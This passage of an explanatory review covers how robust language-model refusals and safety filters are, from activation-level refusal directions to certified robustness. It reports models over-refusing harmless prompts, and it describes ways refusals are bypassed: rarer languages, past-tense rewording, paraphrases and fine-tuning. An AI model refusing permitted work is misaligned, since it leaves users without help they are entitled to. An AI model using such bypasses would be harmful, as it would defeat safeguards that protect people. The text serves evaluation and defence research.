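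The models' activations may explain why they refused fewer harmful prompts in the rarer languages. Aziz and colleagues scored each prompt's harmfulness by projecting its activation onto the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. In most of the rarer languages, a random harmful prompt still scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in the common languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

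Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations, and the rarer languages needed a larger addition. For a single prompt, the size of the smallest addition that restores the refusal is an upper bound on the prompt's distance from the refusal boundary in activation space. They report only averages over groups of languages, so we cannot recover the distances for individual prompts.

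They also trained a small classifier on the activations to decide when to strengthen or weaken refusals, and adjusted its threshold for each rare language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. In these languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

### Repeating the same request

Larsen ran each prompt 20 times and classified each response as compliance, a partial answer or a refusal. On average across the four models, 24.9 percent of prompts received more than one verdict. Part of this variation comes from treating partial answers as a separate category. The share falls to 17.8 percent if they count as compliance and to 11.4 percent if they count as refusals.

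The judge adds some noise. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 prompts each produced five identical replies at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), rounding changed between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of verdicts from one run to the next at temperature zero.

The variation between runs depends strongly on the topic. For 89 percent of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, whereas at least 16 agreed for each of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the model uncertain about copyright.

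Twenty runs are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. The table compares the results with a single reply at temperature 0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
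|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly called one safe reply in 10,000 harmful, 63 percent of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. Olmo's result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. Even if every harmful verdict on Olmo's replies were a false alarm, the rate would be about one in 50,000, assuming false alarms were equally likely for every reply. False alarms at that rate could not explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate may differ between models.

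Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful replies from fewer samples. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 10 percent of the altered model's replies are harmful and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, 500 samples contain about 50 harmful replies with a weight of 0.001 each. The estimated rate for the original model is then $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

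Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no intention to deceive the model, can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If the model refuses whenever it does not give a harmful reply, a rise in that probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99999 to 0.999. This crosses a refusal threshold of 0.9999 but remains far above one of 0.5.

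### A geometric score for fragile refusals

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that should indicate, before anyone changes a model, how easily fine-tuning will weaken its refusals. At each layer, they look for the direction in which the activations of the safety-trained model vary much more than those of the base model it came from. They then measure the gap $d_\ell$ between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, in standard deviations. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

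$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1-|\cos\theta_\ell|\bigr),$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between this direction and a standard refusal direction, the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. A high score is supposed to mean fragile refusals. It results from a wide gap, especially in later layers, along a direction unrelated to the standard one.

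The score describes two groups of prompts, so it does not show how far any single prompt is from a different verdict. A wide gap between the groups raises the fragility score, even though it could just as well leave more room for a boundary between them.

The evidence that the score predicts behaviour is weak. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned five models that had complied with at most 4 percent of harmful requests. After training on 200 harmless examples, four complied with all 50 harmful test requests. Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest score, complied with 68 percent on average over three runs. But even if the score had no predictive value, the exceptional model would have the lowest score by chance one time in five, and Gemma had complied with every request after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples.

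Lee and colleagues also removed individual directions from the activations of six models while the models generated replies. In four of the models, removing at least one of the tested directions clearly reduced refusals. The direction the score uses had a clear effect in only one model, so it may often contribute little to how a model refuses.

### Harmless requests near the boundary

Lowering a guardrail's threshold can catch more harmful texts, but it also moves the boundary closer to harmless texts or past them. When Kezins and colleagues lowered BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13, the classifier caught all 100 toxic test examples, up from 86, but it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless ones, up from 6.

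The distance between a harmful and a harmless input limits how far both can be from the decision boundary. Suppose the two inputs are a distance $D$ apart and a classifier with a continuous score judges both correctly. The line segment between them crosses the boundary, so at least one input is within $D/2$ of it. If both inputs have a certified radius larger than $D/2$, the classifier must have judged one of them wrongly.

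In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on such pairs to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. Training only on refusals raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9.5 to 84.8 percent, and unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3 to 0.1 percent. But the refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless, rose from 2 to 74 percent.

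In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless requests, each a close counterpart of a harmful one, and penalized the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. The table shows the effect on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without the added requests | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.9%) | 64 (4.2%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 1,414 (91.9%) | 1,350 (87.7%) |

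The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If harmless and harmful requests were equally common in use, the change would be worthwhile as long as a missed refusal did less than seven times as much damage as a needless one. That is plausible for political persuasion, but much less so for requests about making weapons.

The source of the harmless training data also affects how often the model refuses safe prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues first used replies from another dataset to teach the model when to comply, and it refused 15.2 percent of the safe XSTest prompts. When they used replies that the model had written and a guard model had checked, it refused only 5.2 percent, but unsafe replies rose modestly.

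The experiments cover one topic and mostly one model. The same program generated the training and test pairs, and López-Ávila and colleagues have not fully checked for near-duplicates between the two sets, so the improvement may be smaller on requests that real users write. They also do not report the distance between the two requests in each pair, which we would need to calculate the $D/2$ limit.

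## Choosing a measure and judging a claim of robustness

An evaluator can measure a decision's distance from the boundary directly, bound that distance with a Lipschitz constant, or replace the classifier with a smoothed one and certify the smoothed classifier. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Boundary distance | Lipschitz certificate | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function covered | The classifier as it is | The classifier as it is, if its constant is known | Only the smoothed classifier |
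| Proof or estimate | Exact for a linear probe; otherwise an upper bound from a search, an estimate from a gradient, or a proof from a verifier | Proven lower bound | Lower bound with a stated probability of error |
| Norm | Any, including edits | Usually Euclidean; edits for some text classifiers | Euclidean for Gaussian noise; word edits for masking or deletion |
| Cost per input | One pass for a probe, about 1,000 for a good search, seconds to hours for a proof | One pass | Thousands of passes |
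| Retraining | No | Yes, for useful radii | Usually, or an added denoiser |
| Reach on large language models | Exact for a probe on the activations; upper bounds for the whole model | No useful radius with standard attention | A few words or tokens, or small changes to an image |
| Typical failure | The search misses a closer flip | The constant is too large to be useful, or faulty code makes it too small | Someone applies the radius to the original classifier |

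Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report how much computation certified robustness takes. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier reached 56.1 percent certified accuracy with 2,000 passes per image, while the best LipNeXt network reached 41.2 percent with one pass.

They also propose the proxy certificate, a form of smoothing that needs less computation. They run the full procedure on a few hundred sample images and note which ones it fails to certify. Then they choose a confidence threshold that noisy copies of the failed images rarely exceed. A new image is certified if the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy is above the threshold. With 50 more copies to determine the label, this takes 51 runs of the classifier instead of 2,000. Certified accuracy falls to 48.5 percent at radius 0.14, and from 47.6 to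 28.0 percent at radius 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds only on average over many images.

### Which method to use

For a linear probe on activations, the evaluator should use the exact formula, because the other two methods can at best reproduce its result. If the concern is rounding or someone who can alter the activations, the distance measures robustness directly. If the concern is users, the evaluator also needs a set of rewordings for each request, to measure how far they move the activations and count how many change the verdict.

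For an image-moderation network, the choice depends on what the company can change:

- If it can train a new network and wants a certificate for every upload, it should build a 1-Lipschitz network and accept the loss of accuracy.
- If it has to keep its network but can afford many passes per image, it should use smoothing, with a denoiser in front of the network. The smoothed version then has to make the real decisions. A proxy certificate can handle the easy images and leave the rest to the full procedure, which took 829 passes per image on average in the ImageNet test.
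- If it can do neither, it should search for the smallest change that flips each decision and report the results as upper bounds. A complete verifier may provide proofs if the network is small.

In all three cases, the company should test crops, rotations and screenshots separately, because a small Euclidean radius doesn't cover them.

For a language model that refuses by generating text, no method gives a useful certificate for the whole model. A reasonable procedure is:

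1. Fix the sampling settings, the judge that decides what counts as a refusal, and the refusal rate that the deployment requires.
2. Estimate the refusal rate for each request from repeated runs.
3. Search for edits, paraphrases and translations that push the rate below the requirement, and record the smallest successful change as an upper bound.
4. If the deployment needs a proof, put a small classifier in front of the model and certify that. The proof then covers the classifier's verdicts but not the model's replies.

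The third step can greatly overstate the distance. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that image researchers have a simple way to check an attack, which is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. The attack should then always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without a limit, and people got past refusals that the programs had not. An evaluator should therefore include human testers in the search and treat a failed search as weak evidence of robustness.

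### Five questions for any claim

A company could truthfully advertise the smoothed ImageNet classifier as "certified robust on 70 percent of photographs", because 70.1 percent of the test images had a certificate at radius 0.14. A reader can judge how much that claim means by asking the following five questions in order.

1. **Which function and which space?** The certificate covers a majority vote over noisy copies, not the underlying network. The space is pixels with the Euclidean norm. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.14 moves each value by about a tenth of one brightness level.

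2. **Is it an upper or a lower bound?** It is a lower bound, so no smaller change can flip the verdict. If the company had instead written that "attacks needed an average change of 0.14", the number would be an upper bound, and a better attack might need less.

3. **What share of inputs, and drawn from where?** The share comes from 2,048 ImageNet photographs. A moderation service receives screenshots, memes and drawings, for which the share could be very different. It would be different again for prohibited images alone, which are the ones attackers will alter.

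4. **What is the failure probability?** The full procedure used a confidence level of 99.9 percent. The proxy certificate guarantees something else: on average, at most 5 percent of inputs are both approved and flipped by an attacker. If 1 percent of uploads are prohibited, an attacker could get every one of them approved with the wrong verdict without violating this guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5 percent for rare classes. A company could calibrate the threshold on prohibited images only, but the guarantee would still fail if attackers switched to a new kind of image.

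5. **Was the certified decision correct?** The classifier gave 56.1 percent of the images both a certificate and the right label. The other 14 percent in the advertisement had a certificate for a wrong label.

### Wrong verdicts with large certificates

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, whether or not it is correct. Take the linear probe from earlier, with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, which flags a request if the score is positive. It correctly flags the harmful request at $(3,4)$, which lies at distance 4 from the boundary. Suppose someone sends the same request in a language that the probe handles badly, and its activations are $(-3,-4)$. The score is $-9-16-5=-30$, so the probe doesn't flag the request. The distance to the boundary is $30/5=6$, so this incorrect decision has a larger certificate than the correct one.

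The same thing happens in real classifiers. This table uses the results of Zargarbashi and colleagues for full smoothing on ImageNet. The last column is the share of certified images with the wrong label.

| Network | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Certificates for a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
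| Vision transformer with denoiser | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| Vision transformer with denoiser | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

The vision transformer has more certified images than ResNet-50 at both radii, but a larger share of its certificates are for wrong labels. For both networks, verdicts with larger certified radii are more often correct. A large radius is therefore some evidence that a verdict is right, at least for ordinary photographs. It is much weaker evidence if an attacker chose the input, because the attacker can look for mistakes that lie far from the decision boundary.

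Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the system is running, and that no current method comes close to this. Evaluators can check correctness only on labelled test data, as they do when measuring certified accuracy. A filter that allows every message has no decision boundary and therefore a perfect condition number of zero, but its certified accuracy on harmful messages is also zero.

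### The case against reading certificates as security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security.

**A certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input.** It gives the distance from an input to a different verdict, and a tampered input can have a certificate too. Suppose a filter blocks every number above 0, and an attacker moves a harmful input from 2 to −3. The filter now allows it, with a valid certificate of 3. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on.

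**The attacker may use a different norm.** As with smoothing, a Euclidean radius guarantees robustness only within a much smaller radius in the maximum norm. It also guarantees little against rotations, which can look minor to a person but move the input a large Euclidean distance.

**The size of a radius is hard to interpret.** A ball of radius 2 around an image might contain every other image in the dataset or none of them. Many certified radii are too small to cover every change that people can't see. Evaluators can make a radius easier to interpret by reporting the typical distance between inputs with different correct verdicts.

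**Certificates can help attackers.** An attacker who sees the certified radius knows that no change smaller than it will flip the decision, and can start searching farther out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For a Lipschitz network, however, the radius is the margin divided by a constant, so hiding it doesn't help if the attacker can see the scores.

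**The code may be insecure.** Cullen and colleagues call for open, audited software, with good reason. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a bug in a published certifier that an attacker could exploit by choosing a model's initial weights. The certifier then certified non-robust decisions as robust, even after the user had trained the model to be robust.

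**Buyers cannot compare the methods.** Papers rarely report time, memory and potential for parallel computing consistently. The annual verification competition does, but it does not cover smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

**The word "guarantee" may make people careless.** A company with a certified model might neglect its other protections. Cullen and colleagues support this prediction mainly by analogy with data privacy, where formal guarantees can end up being used as advertising.

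They also accept the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they expect the false confidence to outweigh it. Nobody has measured whether it does.

### The case for a minimal requirement

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended this research in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* The $\ell_p$ norms are a family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. Mangal and colleagues argue that a model is unfit for critical uses if an invisible change to the input changes its verdict, so a certificate against such changes is a minimal requirement. They do not claim that a small certified radius makes a system secure.

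They also argue that norms are the basis for handling other changes. For example, the rotations of an image do not form a ball in pixel space, but one can limit the angle and certify every rotation within that limit. A more general notion of similarity would be hard to certify. If one used a second model to test whether two images had the same meaning, an attacker could try to fool both models at once.

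A certificate holds against every attack within one class of changes, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within that radius. The proof assumes that inputs with different correct verdicts are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that a change of up to $\epsilon$ never alters the correct verdict.

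Another of their theorems states that if a system accepts only inputs with a certificate of radius $\epsilon$, no accepted input is an adversarial example. The theorem assumes that the attacker cannot change an input by more than $\epsilon$. In the example of the filter that blocks numbers above 0, the attacker moved the input by 5 and the certificate was 3. If the attacker's limit had been 3, an allowed input at −3 could not have come from a blocked one. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker's limit is known, so the disagreement is largely about whether a defender can know it.

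Mangal and colleagues also recommend building certification into training. In a 2021 competition, proving robustness after training could take five minutes per image, even for a small network. They prefer to train Lipschitz networks, which still don't work well with attention.

### Testing both cases on harmful requests

An uploader trying to get a prohibited image past a filter can change it only so much, because viewers must still recognize it. This limit is loose, since a cropped or mirrored picture is still recognizable. But a filter that fails after an invisible change is clearly defective, so it makes sense to require that image filters at least withstand invisible changes.

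For text, a sensible requirement would cover only edits that never change the meaning, such as extra spaces. The earlier questions about making a comb and making a bomb differ by one character but deserve different verdicts, so a filter that ignored every one-character edit would get one of them wrong. The pair also violates the assumption behind the accuracy theorem. Checking edits that preserve meaning often requires no norm. For example, one extra space can go in 51 places in a 50-character message, so 51 passes are enough to check them all.

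Meeting this requirement does little to stop a determined attacker, who can change every word of a request and keep its harmful intent. Schwinn and colleagues point out that attacks on language models usually have no limit on distance, and that putting a request in the past tense got past most leading models at the time. A text certificate might cover a change from "How do I" to "How did people", which replaces only two words, but a translation replaces all of them. Pinneri and Louizos also set no limit on the number of edits in the paraphrases that flipped guard models' verdicts in their tests.

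One could instead measure the distance between sentence vectors, which are meant to be close when two messages have similar meanings. But a model computes those vectors, so the objection about fooling a second model applies too. An attacker can look for a harmful message whose vector is far from those of known harmful messages, and a certificate around the known ones won't cover it.

Cullen and colleagues therefore make the stronger argument about harmful requests. A certificate for a text filter is a useful test against trivial edits, but nobody should present it as protection against people who rewrite their requests.

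Whether the research is worth continuing remains an open question. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on robustness to small changes to inputs, and that the problems with language models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that researchers should study narrower problems with measurable results. They suggest, for example, testing whether a model keeps a key secret unless the user enters a particular phrase, because success is easy to check. They acknowledge that progress on such problems could create false confidence about real attacks. They also see an advantage in language, because filters can examine the meaning of requests and replies, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label.

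### What the international standard asks for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published a standard on proving robustness, ISO/IEC 24029-2, as the second part of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The standard describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification.

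The developer describes the system as a mathematical model, states a requirement, and then uses a tool such as a verifier to check whether the model meets it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive". An accurate report needs the third category, because a verifier that runs out of time has neither proved that the requirement holds nor found a counterexample.

The ISO standard requires developers to specify the network's domain, its set of possible inputs, using clearly defined attributes. It recommends that these attributes have limits and that the training data be representative of what the network will receive in use. To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, the developer must state a stability property, which describes how far the output stays the same when the input varies.

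A stability property can concern either whether the variation stays below a threshold, as in a certificate at a fixed radius, or how large the stable domain can be. For a ball around one input, finding the largest stable domain means finding the boundary distance. ISO/IEC warns that a proof about one test input does not extend to other inputs. In its example, the network has correctly classified an image as a car and must give the same label for every rotation within 5 degrees, so the example covers correctness as well as stability.

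The standard also covers checking robustness during design, validation, deployment and operation. Repeated checks matter for safety filters because a model update or a change in what users send can make old measurements obsolete.

For text, the standard's examples of attributes are the words in a sentence and a maximum sentence length. Neither identifies which sentences have the same intent. The developer has to decide which changes to cover, so a statement that a filter was "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" means little unless it also specifies the domain and the stability property.

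### A model report for a probe

The following report is invented. A company uses a linear probe on a chatbot's activations to flag requests for help with fraud. It tested the probe on 2,000 such requests that users sent in one month. Distances are Euclidean, measured in the activation space of one layer, and cover only the requests that the probe flagged.

| Measurement | Invented result | How to read it |
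|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 1,900 of 2,000 | The probe missed 5 percent without any attack |
| Distance at the 1st percentile | 0.2 | 19 flagged requests are closer to the boundary than this |
| Distance at the 10th percentile | 1.1 | 190 flagged requests are closer than this |
| Distance at the 50th percentile | 4.0 | Half of the flagged requests are closer than this |
| Certified share at radius 1 | 86.5% | 1,730 of the 2,000 requests were flagged and are at least 1 from the boundary |
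| Verdicts changed by rounding | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | These verdicts depend on how the company runs the model |

The low percentiles matter most for security, because an attacker can choose which request to send. A probe with a median of 8 and a 1st percentile of 0.01 would be more robust on a typical request but less robust on its most fragile ones. The 1st percentile is also the least certain of the three, since it depends on about 20 requests.

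Suppose the company finds that the typical rewording moves the activations by 3. A rewording of that size cannot flip the decision on a request at the median distance of 4.0 from the boundary, whatever its direction. It might flip the decision on a request at a distance of 1.1 if it moves the activations towards the boundary.

The certified share has no failure probability because the distance formula is exact for a linear probe. It is a share of all 2,000 fraudulent requests. If the company divided by the 1,900 flagged requests instead, it could report 91 percent, but that would leave out the 100 requests the probe missed. The company should also publish the same measurements for harmless requests, because a probe that flags everything would get a perfect score on this table.

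For the rounding test, the company ran each request alone in 32-bit arithmetic and again in bfloat16 in a batch of 32. The decision changed for six of the 2,000 requests, so the true rate for similar requests is probably between 0.1 and 0.7 percent. The company should look up the distances of those six requests. If they are all below 0.2, ordinary rounding is a plausible explanation. If one is at 4.0, the company should look for a software error.
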